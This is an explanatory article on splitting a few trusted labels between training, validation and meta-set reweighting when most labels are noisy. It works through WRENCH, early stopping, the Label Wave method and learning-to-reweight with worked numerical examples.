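# Dividing a small set of trusted labels between training and validation when most labels are noisy

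## The problem: many noisy labels, few trusted ones

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. For a model that sorts film reviews by sentiment, each example is a review and its label is "positive" or "negative". Good labels are expensive because someone competent has to read each example and decide. Developers therefore often pay for a few careful labels and get the rest cheaply from crowd workers, hand-written rules, weaker models or the text next to a picture on a shopping site. Training on cheap labels in place of careful annotation is called weak supervision.

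The large set of cheap labels is called noisy because some of the labels are wrong and nothing marks which ones. The carefully made labels are called trusted, or sometimes clean, gold or ground-truth labels. "Trusted" is slightly more accurate than the other names because even careful labels can be wrong. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists mistakes by experts and disagreement between experts among the main sources of label noise, alongside poor-quality inputs and accidental clicks.

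A project with plenty of noisy labels and few trusted ones has to decide how to spend the trusted ones.

### Training, choosing and measuring a model

Suppose a team has 20,000 film reviews with noisy labels and 1,000 with trusted labels. The model learns from the training set, here the 20,000 reviews with noisy labels. An algorithm goes through them and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its predictions move towards the labels. The team keeps a second set of labelled examples, the validation set, out of training and uses it to choose between versions of the model. Here the validation set is 500 of the trusted reviews. If version A gets 430 of them right and version B gets 445, the team keeps B. The other 500 trusted reviews are the test set, which plays no part in any choice. The team uses it once, at the end, to measure how good B is.

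The team soon has many versions of the model. Some differ in their hyperparameters, the settings the team fixes before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. Others are checkpoints from a single run, which are copies of the model saved at different moments of training, for instance after each full pass through the 20,000 reviews. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on validation data instead of the last one. If validation accuracy after three successive passes is 84%, 88% and 86%, early stopping keeps the second checkpoint.

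Most of the text experiments discussed below start from a pre-trained model, which has already learned a good deal about language from a large body of text without task labels. Fine-tuning trains the model further, for a much shorter time, on labelled examples of the task. For example, RoBERTa, a 2019 language model used throughout this literature, becomes a review classifier after fine-tuning on labelled reviews.

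### Four uses for a trusted label

The team can put a trusted label in the training set, in the validation set to help choose a model, or in the test set for the final measurement. It can also put the label in a meta set, which is used to weight the noisy data. An algorithm uses the model's loss on the meta set (a number for how far the model's predictions fall from the labels) to set how much each noisy example counts. If giving a noisy review more weight lowers that loss, the algorithm raises its weight.

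One label cannot validly serve all of these purposes for the same model, because every use except the last lets information about the label into the model. Training does so most directly. A large network can memorise the label of a review, and the team then learns almost nothing from a perfect score on that review about how the network will do on the next one. A meta set leaks information more slowly, because the algorithm never fits the model to its labels directly and only adjusts the weights on the training examples until the model does well on the meta set.

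People tend to underrate the leak that comes from choosing. Take 50 versions of a model, every one with a true accuracy of 80%, and 100 validation reviews. Chance alone spreads the measured scores with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. The best of 50 independent scores will on average lie about two and a quarter standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores around 89%. The team announces 89% and owns an 80% model. Real versions of a model resemble one another, their mistakes overlap, and the inflation is smaller than this, but it does not go away. That is why the test set exists.

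A team can use a group of labels to choose its settings and then train on the same group, as long as it measures the result on other labels. It can't do the reverse, because once a model has trained on a label, that label is no longer a fair test of that model. Cross-validation gets more use out of a small set of labels. The team splits its labels into several parts, trains on all but one, scores the model on the part left out, and repeats this until it has left out each part once. This takes one training run per part, and if the team uses the scores to choose the best candidate, it can't also use them as the final measurement.

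### Random and systematic noise

How much a project needs trusted labels depends on the kind of errors in its noisy ones. Random noise does not depend on the input. For example, one review in five might be mislabelled regardless of what it says. Cordeiro and Carneiro call this symmetric noise and think it unlikely to represent a realistic situation, although it is the main baseline in experiments. Systematic noise recurs on recognisable kinds of input. In a middle case, the error depends only on the true class. For example, pictures of trucks tend to be labelled "automobile", but every truck is equally likely to be mislabelled this way. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), another survey, observes that most algorithms up to then dealt only with noise that does not depend on the features of the individual example, because noise that does depend on them is hard to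 model.

The difference is easy to see in symbols. With two classes, write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that a review with text $x$ is truly positive, $\rho$ for the chance that its label flips, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ for the probability that its noisy label is positive. Then

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2\rho)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as $\rho$ is below one half, $\tilde\eta$ lies above one half exactly where $\eta$ does, so a model that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly would still give the right answers. The noise reduces the signal to $1-2\rho$ times its original strength, but more data makes up for that. With random flips at 20%, 100 similar negative reviews have about 80 negative labels, give or take 4, and 10,000 have about 8,000, give or take 40, so the majority label is correct and its share varies less as the data grows.

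If the flip rate varies with the text, $\rho$ becomes $\rho(x)$. For any kind of review where $\rho(x)$ exceeds one half, the factor is negative and the majority noisy label is wrong. Collecting more noisy labels then makes the model more confident in the wrong label.

Keyword rules produce errors of this sort. In *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2020) labelled IMDb film reviews with short rules. One marks a review positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". Another marks it negative if it contains "than this", "than the film" or "than the movie", presumably because such phrases often compare the film unfavourably with another. Both rules are sensible, but the first marks "A talented cast cannot save this script" positive, and the second marks "No comedy this year is funnier than this" negative. A third rule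 marks a review positive if a word such as "would" or "highly" appears somewhere before "recommend". As printed, it also matches "I would not recommend this film to anyone".

The rule makes that mistake on every review with the phrase, however many there are. The phrase is easy to recognise, so a model can learn the mistake as easily as it learns a correct pattern. Other rules will sometimes outvote the bad one, so the combined labels don't always repeat the mistake. Still, in a later benchmark that adopted five of the rules, the average rule was right on about 70% of the reviews it applied to, and a majority vote among the five gets about 74% of test reviews right.

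Both theory and experiments suggest that systematic noise is the harder problem. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that when the noise may depend on the input, the worst-case excess error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy examples is impossible without either some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. Noise from an ordinary set of rules may be less harmful than this worst case. In experiments, *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that even small amounts of feature-dependent noise could lower accuracy significantly. The worst damage came from label flips that created a false boundary between the classes far from the true one. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also found feature-dependent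 noise more harmful than noise that depends only on the class.

This distinction matters for the budget because more noisy labels can substitute for trusted ones when the noise is random, but not when it is systematic. If noisy labels are systematically wrong on sentences like "I would not recommend this film", adding more of them repeats the error, whereas a trusted label corrects it.

### The validation labels that nobody counted

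One would expect research on weak supervision to keep careful accounts of its trusted labels. Much of it did not, and the standard benchmark made the omission easy to miss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *WRENCH*, gathered 22 datasets with cheap labels so that researchers could compare methods on equal terms. Beside the noisy training sets they supplied large trusted validation sets. The IMDb dataset has 20,000 noisy training examples, 2,500 trusted validation examples and another 2,500 for testing. Eight of the datasets, which later critics of the practice reused, have these sizes:

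| Dataset | Task | Noisy training examples | Trusted validation examples | Validation as share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of business reviews | 30,400 | 3,800 | 12.5% |
| AGNews | Topic of news articles | 96,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |
| TREC | Type of question | 4,965 | 500 | 10.1% |
| SemEval | Relation between two things in a text | 1,749 | 200 | 11.4% |
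| ChemProt | Relation between chemicals and proteins | 12,861 | 1,607 | 12.5% |
| CoNLL-03 | Names in news text | 14,041 | 3,250 | 23.1% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 | Names in mixed text | 115,812 | 5,000 | 4.3% |

On BC5CDR, a biomedical dataset in the same collection, the two sets are the same size, at 500 each.

Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as one in which the final model trains without seeing any ground-truth training labels, and they left out methods that openly use extra clean data to repair the noisy labels. The description is literally correct, but the appendix explains that they used the validation set both to decide when to stop training and to choose hyperparameters. For COSINE, the self-training method behind the best results on most of the text classification tasks, the published grid contains 72 combinations of settings. With three runs per combination, that makes 216 training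 runs, all compared on the same trusted labels. The best weak-supervision pipeline for IMDb reached 88.86% accuracy, against 93.25% for a RoBERTa model that trained on the true labels of the whole training set. The weak-supervision result relied on 2,500 trusted labels as well as 20,000 noisy ones.

Ren and colleagues, who wrote the rules, put 10% of each dataset into a validation set for early stopping and tuning, and ran 1,350 trials with different settings. On IMDb, the average trial scored 78.0% on the test set, while the settings they reported scored 82.9%. The difference gives some idea of what the validation labels contributed. A team without them would have to choose settings without comparing their results and could expect a score nearer the average, though an experienced team would presumably avoid the worst settings.

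This doesn't invalidate the ranking of methods within WRENCH, since all of them could use the same validation labels. But the ranking doesn't show whether a team with 2,500 trusted labels should use weak supervision at all. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) raised this question in *Weaker Than You Think*. They pointed out that a real project could have trained on those validation examples, and found that plain fine-tuning on them beat the weak-supervision methods in almost all cases.

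Researchers in two neighbouring fields had already made the same complaint. One field is semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) pointed to experiments on SVHN, a dataset of digit images. In many papers, researchers trained on 1,000 labels, as if labels were scarce, but tuned on a validation set of roughly 7,000. In practice, anyone who had those 7,000 labels would train on them. When Oliver and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of the size of the labelled training set, they could no longer tell the competing methods apart.

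The other field was few-shot learning, in which a language model takes on a task after seeing only a handful of examples, often in the prompt, the text that sets the task. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had been using many held-out examples to choose the wording of prompts. They called this tuned few-shot learning and reserved "true few-shot learning" for cases where no examples are available beyond the handful. They tested nine language models with five examples per task. Prompts chosen by cross-validation on those five examples, or by a related criterion, fell 5 to 7 percentage points short of the best prompt on average, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. The models are now old, but the comparison that Perez and colleagues proposed has held up better. They proposed comparing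 a tuned method with ordinary supervised learning that gets the same total number of labels, counting both training and validation.

### The same question for reward models

Developers of AI assistants face a similar choice when they train on human judgements. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A reward model learns from many such labels to score any answer, and developers then train another model to produce answers that score well. Cheap preference labels come from crowd workers or AI judges, and they can err systematically, for instance by favouring the longer answer. Careful judgements by people who know the subject and check the facts are slow and expensive. This case closely resembles the film reviews, with two differences. Careful judges may disagree about which answer is better, so the trusted labels are less reliable. Also, the second model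 is trained to raise its scores from the reward model, so it can learn to exploit systematic errors in them. A developer with a few hundred careful judgements and many cheap ones has to decide whether to use the careful ones to train the reward model, to help choose between versions of it, or to measure it on judgements held back for that purpose.

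## Using trusted labels to decide when to stop training

When some training labels are wrong, the last checkpoint of a run is often worse than an earlier one. Early stopping is the usual remedy, but it requires a way to identify the best checkpoint, and trusted labels are the obvious choice. How many trusted labels are needed, and whether something easier to obtain would work, depends on how networks learn from wrong labels.

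### Networks fit the pattern first and the wrong labels later

Large networks can memorise wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, with a random one. An image network called Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, with the same settings used for the true labels. It scored about 10% on test pictures, the level expected from guessing. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

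The wrong labels take longer to learn, however. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels. Validation accuracy peaked well before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. They also trained a network for a single pass over the data from 100 different starting points. With real labels, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. With random labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that networks first learn patterns that many examples share, which random labels mostly lack.

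The training loss helps to explain the order. Take film reviews with 20% of the labels flipped at random, and a network that so far knows only the general pattern of positive and negative language. With the logistic loss, the standard choice for two classes, each review pulls on the network with strength

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where the margin $m$ is positive if the network agrees with the review's label and grows with its confidence. At the start $m$ is near zero and every review pulls about equally hard. Four in five pull towards the true pattern, so the network learns it. The two sides balance when

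$$\frac{0.8}{1+e^{m}} = \frac{0.2}{1+e^{-m}},$$

which gives $e^m = 4$. The network then puts 80% probability on the true class. At that point a correctly labelled review pulls with strength 0.2 and a mislabelled one with strength 0.8. The general pattern has nothing more to give, so the network can only lower its loss by learning things peculiar to single reviews, such as an actor's unusual name. The mislabelled reviews pull four times as hard in that direction.

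*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a small convolutional network follows this two-stage course. Each input combines a part shared by every example of its true class with a random part unique to that example. In the first stage, the network learns the shared parts and assigns every training example to its true class, even the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, it uses the unique parts to fit some of the wrong labels. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the flip rate, or 10% when one label in five is flipped. This bound assumes that test inputs reuse the random parts of the training inputs with some extra noise, so it doesn't predict the error on real data. The proof also assumes that labels are flipped at random.

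Training too long on noisy labels can lower test accuracy. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a large image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomly changed. The last checkpoint scored 74.2% on the test set, and the checkpoint that did best on 5,000 held-out labels scored 90.1%. At 20% noise the two scores were 86.3% and 93.6%. With a loss function designed to resist noise, however, the last checkpoint scored 92.7% at 40% noise and the chosen one 92.5%. A team that uses such a loss has much less to gain from stopping early, and so less reason to set aside trusted labels for deciding when to stop.

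### How many trusted labels the choice needs

Suppose two checkpoints of the review classifier differ by 5 percentage points in accuracy and give different answers on 10% of reviews. With two classes, exactly one checkpoint is right on each of those reviews. So only the better checkpoint is right on 7.5% of all reviews, and only the worse one is right on 2.5%. The other 90% of reviews don't affect the difference in accuracy.

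For one validation review, let $D$ be $1$ if only the better checkpoint is right, $-1$ if only the worse one is, and $0$ otherwise. The mean of $D$ is $0.05$ and its variance is $0.1 - 0.05^2 = 0.0975$. The team picks the worse checkpoint when the sum of $D$ over its $n$ validation reviews comes out negative. By the normal approximation, the chance of that is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.0975}}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.16\sqrt{n}),$$

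where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives about 24% with 20 labels, 13% with 50 and 1% with 200.

Twenty labels do so badly because, on average, only two of them fall on reviews where the checkpoints differ. An exact calculation for 20 labels shows that the checkpoints tie 25% of the time and the worse one leads 12% of the time. If the team tosses a coin after a tie, it picks the worse checkpoint about 25% of the time, so the approximation is close even with only 20 labels.

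Small differences are much harder to detect. If the checkpoints still disagree on 10% of reviews but are only 1 point apart in accuracy, a team using 200 labels will pick the worse one 33% of the time. With 2,500 labels, the size of the IMDb validation set in WRENCH, this still happens about 6% of the time. But a mistake now lowers accuracy by only 1 point. The average drop in accuracy with 200 labels is a third of a point, whereas with 20 labels and a 5-point gap it is 1.2 points. A couple of hundred trusted labels are therefore enough to avoid a bad checkpoint, but not to reliably find the best of several good ones.

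A real run has more than two checkpoints, and each additional one raises the chance that a worse checkpoint scores highest by luck. With 50 labels, at least one of nine checkpoints that are each 5 points worse than the best will outscore it about 46% of the time, compared with 13% for a single worse checkpoint. With 200 labels, the figure for nine checkpoints is about 7%. These figures assume that the chance errors in the scores are independent and of the size just calculated. Successive checkpoints in one run share many of their mistakes, so their errors aren't independent and the risk is usually lower. The risk is closer to these figures when the checkpoints come from separate runs with different settings.

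The selected candidate's score is also too high, for the reason given earlier. With 10 independent and equally good candidates, the best score averages 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. With 216, the number of runs behind the published COSINE grid, it averages about 2.8 above. Because this inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, adding validation labels reduces it more than testing fewer candidates does.

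Some teams smooth the validation curve before choosing. For example, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tuned settings such as the learning rate on the average validation accuracy over ten epochs (full passes through the training data). Averaging removes some of the jumps from one epoch to the next, but it doesn't remove the effect of which examples happened to end up in the validation set, because every epoch is scored on the same ones.

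### Whether noisy labels can do the choosing

Chen and colleagues held out 5,000 labels from the noisy CIFAR-10 training set. Although these labels were noisy too, using them to choose when to stop training recovered 16 points of accuracy at 40% noise.

For two classes and random flips, the reason takes one line of algebra. Let a model's true accuracy be $A$ and let each validation label flip with probability $e$. A correct prediction matches the noisy label if the label has not flipped, and a wrong prediction matches it if the label has. The measured accuracy is therefore

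$$M = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + (1-2e)A.$$

As long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the expected score on noisy labels, $M$, rises with the true accuracy, $A$, so the better model has the higher expected score. If the team knows $e$, it can also calculate the true accuracy. For example, a score of 74% with a flip rate of 20% means $A = (0.74-0.2)/0.6 = 90\%$.

The price is precision. The gap between two models shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, while the random scatter in the comparison hardly changes, since the models still differ on the same 10% of reviews. To make the choice equally safe, the team needs about

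$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. For the two checkpoints above, 5 points apart, the chance of picking the worse one is:

| Validation labels | Trusted | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| 50 | 13% | 25% | 41% |
| 200 | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 16% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1% |

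Holding out noisy labels to decide when to stop training is often worthwhile because they are plentiful. A team with 20,000 noisy labels can hold out 2,000, which are about as useful for this decision as 720 trusted labels if the flip rate is 20%, but only as useful as 80 if it is 40%.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of classes. They assume that the noise depends only on the true class and that, within each true class, the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. Under these conditions, no classifier can score higher on the noisy labels than a perfect classifier, and as a classifier's score on the noisy labels approaches that maximum, its true accuracy approaches 100%.

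The theorem covers the top of the ranking, but a team usually has to choose among models well below it. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, 40% of the positive ones are mislabeled "negative", and all the negative ones are labeled correctly. Both of the theorem's conditions hold. Model A gets 90% of positive and 70% of negative reviews right, for a true accuracy of 80%. Model B gets 60% and 95% right, for a true accuracy of 77.5%. Noise shrinks the difference between the models on positive reviews to a fifth of its true size but leaves the difference on negative reviews unchanged. Model A therefore scores 64% on the noisy labels and model B scores 73.5%, so the team picks the worse model however many noisy labels it has. A perfect model would still rank first, with 80% on the noisy labels.

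Chen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, a model's accuracy on the whole noisy distribution is, with 99% probability, no more than 4.8 points below its measured score. They conclude that even a small noisy validation set is reliable, which seems too generous. The bound applies to a single model fixed in advance. For the best of 216 candidates, the standard method of dividing the 1% risk among them widens the bound to 7.1 points. The bound also applies to accuracy on noisy labels, so with random flips at 20%, a 4.8-point error in noisy accuracy corresponds to an 8-point error in true accuracy.

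Their most realistic test used Clothing1M, a dataset of about a million clothing pictures with noisy labels. They chose checkpoints once with 14,000 trusted labels and once with 14,000 noisy ones. Ordinary training gave 69.0% test accuracy with trusted validation and 69.1% with noisy validation. With DivideMix, a stronger method that trains two networks together, trusted validation gave about half a point higher accuracy. These small differences are encouraging, but for ordinary training the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by only about 1 point in either case, so a poor validation set couldn't have done much harm. Most of these experiments used images, but Zhu and colleagues later compared trusted, noisy and no validation data on eight language datasets.

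Pickler and colleagues also chose their stopping epochs with noisy labels. They call a noisy validation set "typically the only available option" because making a clean one takes manual work. They warn that biased noise in the validation labels can also bias the assessment of the model. Their results suggest that errors in real datasets are often structured, with an example confused among a few related classes instead of mislabelled at random.

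When label noise is systematic, validation on noisy labels can score a worse model above a better one. Suppose a keyword rule labels every review and is right on 80% of them. A model that copies the rule exactly has a true accuracy of 80%, but it scores 100% on held-out labels from the same rule. Suppose a second model corrects the rule on 12% of reviews, repeats the rule's mistake on 8%, and makes a mistake of its own on 4%. Its true accuracy is 88%, but it scores 84%, because it agrees with the rule on the 8% where both are wrong and the 76% where both are right. A perfect model would score 80%, the lowest of the three.

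The problem is realistic in weak supervision, where the validation labels would come from the same rules as the training labels. A classifier that only copied the majority vote of the five IMDb rules would agree with it on every review, while a perfect classifier would agree on only about 74%. Fifty trusted labels would be a better guide than any number of noisy ones. If two models differ by 8 points in accuracy and disagree on 16% of reviews, as the copy and the 88% model do, choosing between them with 50 trusted labels picks the worse one only about 7% of the time.

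### Stopping without any validation labels

Every validation set takes labels away from training. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) propose Label Wave, a method that doesn't need a validation set. It tracks the model's predictions on the noisy training set and looks for the point where they stop becoming more stable.

After each epoch, the algorithm records which class the model predicts for every training example. It then counts the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

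$$PC_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\right].$$

Here $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the prediction for example $i$ after epoch $t$, and the bracket is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they don't. The count doesn't use the given labels. Because the count fluctuates, the algorithm averages it over the last $k$ epochs. The algorithm saves the model whenever this average reaches a new low. If the average then fails to improve for a set number of epochs, called the patience, training stops and the team keeps the last saved model.

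Suppose 4,000 of 20,000 reviews change class in the second epoch, and 2,600, 1,900, 1,700, 2,100, 2,500 and 2,800 change in the next six. With $k=3$, the averages from the fourth epoch on are 2,833, 2,067, 1,900, 2,100 and 2,467. The average is lowest at epoch 6, so with a patience of two, training stops after epoch 8 and the team keeps the model from epoch 6.

The method relies on a behaviour that Yuan and colleagues observed during training. As the network learns the general pattern, fewer and fewer of its predictions change. When it starts to fit the mislabelled examples, it also disturbs its predictions on correctly labelled ones. In their main example, after this point the network no longer gave stable correct predictions over eight consecutive epochs for more than half of the correctly labelled training examples. Later, the predictions settle again as the network memorises individual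 labels. The algorithm therefore stops at the first local minimum in the number of changed predictions, because the lowest number in the whole run could come at the end, when the network has already memorised the errors.

Yuan and colleagues compared the chosen checkpoint with the best one in the same run, which they identified with the test labels. They reported gaps of less than 1 point across various networks, datasets, noise rates and training settings. For instance, with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, the best checkpoint averaged 80.0% test accuracy and the chosen one 79.5%. The table has some errors, including two rows where the chosen checkpoint scores higher than the best one, which is impossible by definition, but they are too small to change the overall result.

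They also compared Label Wave with holding out part of the training set for validation, again at 40% random noise:

| Training set | 5% held out | 10% held out | 20% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 78.9% | 77.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7% | 48.4% | 46.0% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. The figures are for ordinary training. Label Wave also came out ahead with six training methods designed for noisy labels, although with one of them it beat a 5% hold-out on CIFAR-10 by only 0.2 points.

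Some of the advantage comes from having more training data. Label Wave trains on all 50,000 pictures, while a hold-out of 5% to 30% removes 2,500 to 15,000 of them. To separate this effect from that of the stopping method, Yuan and colleagues used the same subsets of 250 to 16,000 pictures both to count prediction changes and as validation sets, and compared how well each approach ranked the checkpoints. They report that counting prediction changes ranked the checkpoints more accurately. The quality of the validation labels is unclear, because the paper's introduction describes validation data as unreliable, but its appendix describes adding noise only to the 80% of pictures used for training.

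The comparison also differs from the choice facing a team with a few trusted labels. Those labels come on top of the 20,000 noisy reviews, so holding them out doesn't shrink the noisy set. The team loses only the chance to use them for something else, such as training. Label Wave is attractive in that case because iteliminates the need for trusted labels when choosing a stopping point, but only then. The number of prediction changes also depends on settings such as the learning rate. At a very low rate, few predictions change because the model's weights barely change, so the team still needs labels to compare runs with different learning rates.

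Yuan and colleagues say that the method does not apply when there is very little or no label noise, and that it may fail under strong regularisation (techniques that restrain a network from fitting individual examples). The network may then never go through the unstable stage, so the count has no clear turning point. They add that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. With 10% noise on CIFAR-10, the method still came within about half a point of the best checkpoint. On their one text dataset, a collection of news articles, they trained a small network on top of ready-made word representations. Fine-tuning a large language model often takes only a few epochs, which leaves little room to compute a three-epoch average and find a turning point. The algorithm can count changes every few hundred updates instead, but Yuan and colleagues' main results don't show how well that would work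 for such models.

Noise that depends on the input is a more serious limit. When Yuan and colleagues tested an artificial version of it, Label Wave again found a checkpoint within one percentage point of the best, but the best was sometimes poor. At 80% noise, the best checkpoint scored 37.5% when the errors were random and 20.6% when they depended on the image. Stopping at the right moment can't help much if the network has learned the errors by then.

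Keyword rules are likely to cause this problem. In the first stage, the network can learn a mistake like the one on "I would not recommend" along with the correct patterns. Its predictions on those reviews then settle down as they would on any others, so the count of changes doesn't reveal the mistake. Trusted validation labels would reveal it if enough of them were on such reviews. The team could then choose a checkpoint that doesn't make the mistake, if the run produced one. Otherwise, the team would have to change what the model learns from.

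## Using trusted labels to weight or correct the noisy examples

If every checkpoint classifies "I would not recommend this film" as praise, the team has to change the training data, but it can't check 20,000 noisy labels by hand. An algorithm can do part of this work by using a small meta set of trusted reviews to change each noisy review's weight in training or replace its label.

### Learning to reweight

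Most early weighting schemes used only the training loss. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) pointed out that methods for noisy labels favour examples with a low loss, because those are more likely to be correctly labelled, while methods for rare classes favour examples with a high loss. In a dataset that is both noisy and unbalanced, a high loss can indicate either a wrong label or a rare class, so they used a small set of examples with trusted labels, called a meta set, to choose the weights.

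Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $f_i(\theta)$ for the loss on noisy example $i$, and $G(\theta)$ for the average loss on the meta set. For each batch of noisy examples, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It writes down a trial update in which each noisy example $i$ has an adjustable weight $\epsilon_i$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta),$$

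where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

2. It computes the meta-set loss after the trial update, $G(\hat\theta(\epsilon))$.
3. It takes the derivative of that loss with respect to each $\epsilon_i$, starting from $\epsilon = 0$. A negative derivative means that a little more weight on example $i$ would lower the meta-set loss.
4. It reverses the sign of each derivative, sets any negative result to zero, and scales the weights so that they add up to one.
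5. It returns to $\theta$ and makes the real update with these weights.

The algorithm then discards the weights and starts again with the next batch. Because the trial weights are all zero, the trial update doesn't actually move the model. The algorithm needs only the derivative, which follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial G(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = \nabla G(\theta)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \epsilon_i} = -\alpha\,\nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_i(\theta).$$

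The weight of example $i$ is therefore proportional to

$$\max\left(0,\ \nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_i(\theta)\right).$$

A noisy example gains weight when its gradient points the same way as the meta set's, because a small step that lowers the example's loss also lowers the meta-set loss. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the weight is zero. Ren and colleagues rule out negative weights because pushing a model away from a label tends to make training unstable. The extra passes through the network roughly triple the training time.

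### A worked example with two words

As an example, a very small review classifier checks only whether a review contains "recommend" and whether it contains "not". It has one parameter for each word, and both start at zero, so it initially gives every review a 50% chance of being positive. With the logistic loss, the gradient for a review is $(p-y)\,x$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of "positive", $y$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, and $x$ records which of the two words occur.

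| Review | Label | Words $x$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would not recommend it" | Negative (trusted) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| "I highly recommend it" | Positive (trusted) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| "Not worth the ticket" | Negative (noisy, right) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
| "I could not recommend this to a friend" | Positive (noisy, wrong) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The average gradient of the two trusted reviews is (0, 0.25). Its dot product with the gradient of the correctly labelled noisy review is 0.125, and its dot product with the gradient of the mislabelled one is −0.125. After clipping and scaling, the correctly labelled review has weight 1 and the mislabelled one has weight 0. With a learning rate of 1, the parameter for "not" moves to −0.5, so the word counts toward a negative review. The meta-set loss falls from 0.693 to 0.584. If both noisy reviews had counted equally, the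 loss would have risen to 0.701.

If the trusted review that says "I would not recommend it" is removed, the meta-set gradient becomes (−0.5, 0). Its product with the mislabelled review is 0.25, and its product with the correct one is zero. The mislabelled review therefore gets all the weight, and the model learns to treat "not" as praise. So the meta set has to include the kinds of review that the rules get wrong. If 2% of reviews contain a phrase like "would not recommend", a random sample of 50 trusted reviews will include none of them about 36% of the time.

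In these experiments, trusted labels also helped far more when the errors had a pattern. Ren and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and gave the algorithm 1,000 trusted ones. Learned weights reached 86.9% accuracy, while random weights, which need no trusted labels, reached 86.1%. On CIFAR-100 the gap was about 3 points. They suspect that random weights make it harder for a network to fit individual examples. In another test, they changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook things. With ten trusted images per class, learned weights reached 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and random weights reached 69.5%.

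The algorithm needed few trusted labels. In a further test on CIFAR-10, where all the mislabeled pictures were assigned to one class, cutting the meta set to 15 pictures lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Ren and colleagues conclude that the meta set restrains training more than it serves as training data. These results don't settle whether the same labels would help more as ordinary training data.

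### Weighting functions, corrected labels and confusion tables

Later methods use the same trusted labels to learn other things. Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net (2019) learns a function that takes the training loss of an example and returns its weight. The function is itself a small neural network, with parameters $\phi$. Write $V_\phi(\ell_i)$ for the weight it gives to an example with loss $\ell_i$. After a trial update, the algorithm changes $\phi$ in the direction

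$$\sum_i \left(\nabla G\cdot\nabla f_i\right)\frac{\partial V_\phi(\ell_i)}{\partial \phi}.$$

Helpful examples raise the weight given to examples with similar loss, and harmful ones lower it. The trusted labels therefore determine whether a high loss should raise or lower an example's weight, which the older schemes left ambiguous.

A function that weights examples by their loss alone always gives two examples with the same loss the same weight. This is a problem when the noisy labels come from keyword rules. Once the model has learned to treat "would not recommend" as praise, the mislabelled reviews have a low loss, just like the correctly labelled ones, so a function that favours low losses gives them full weight.

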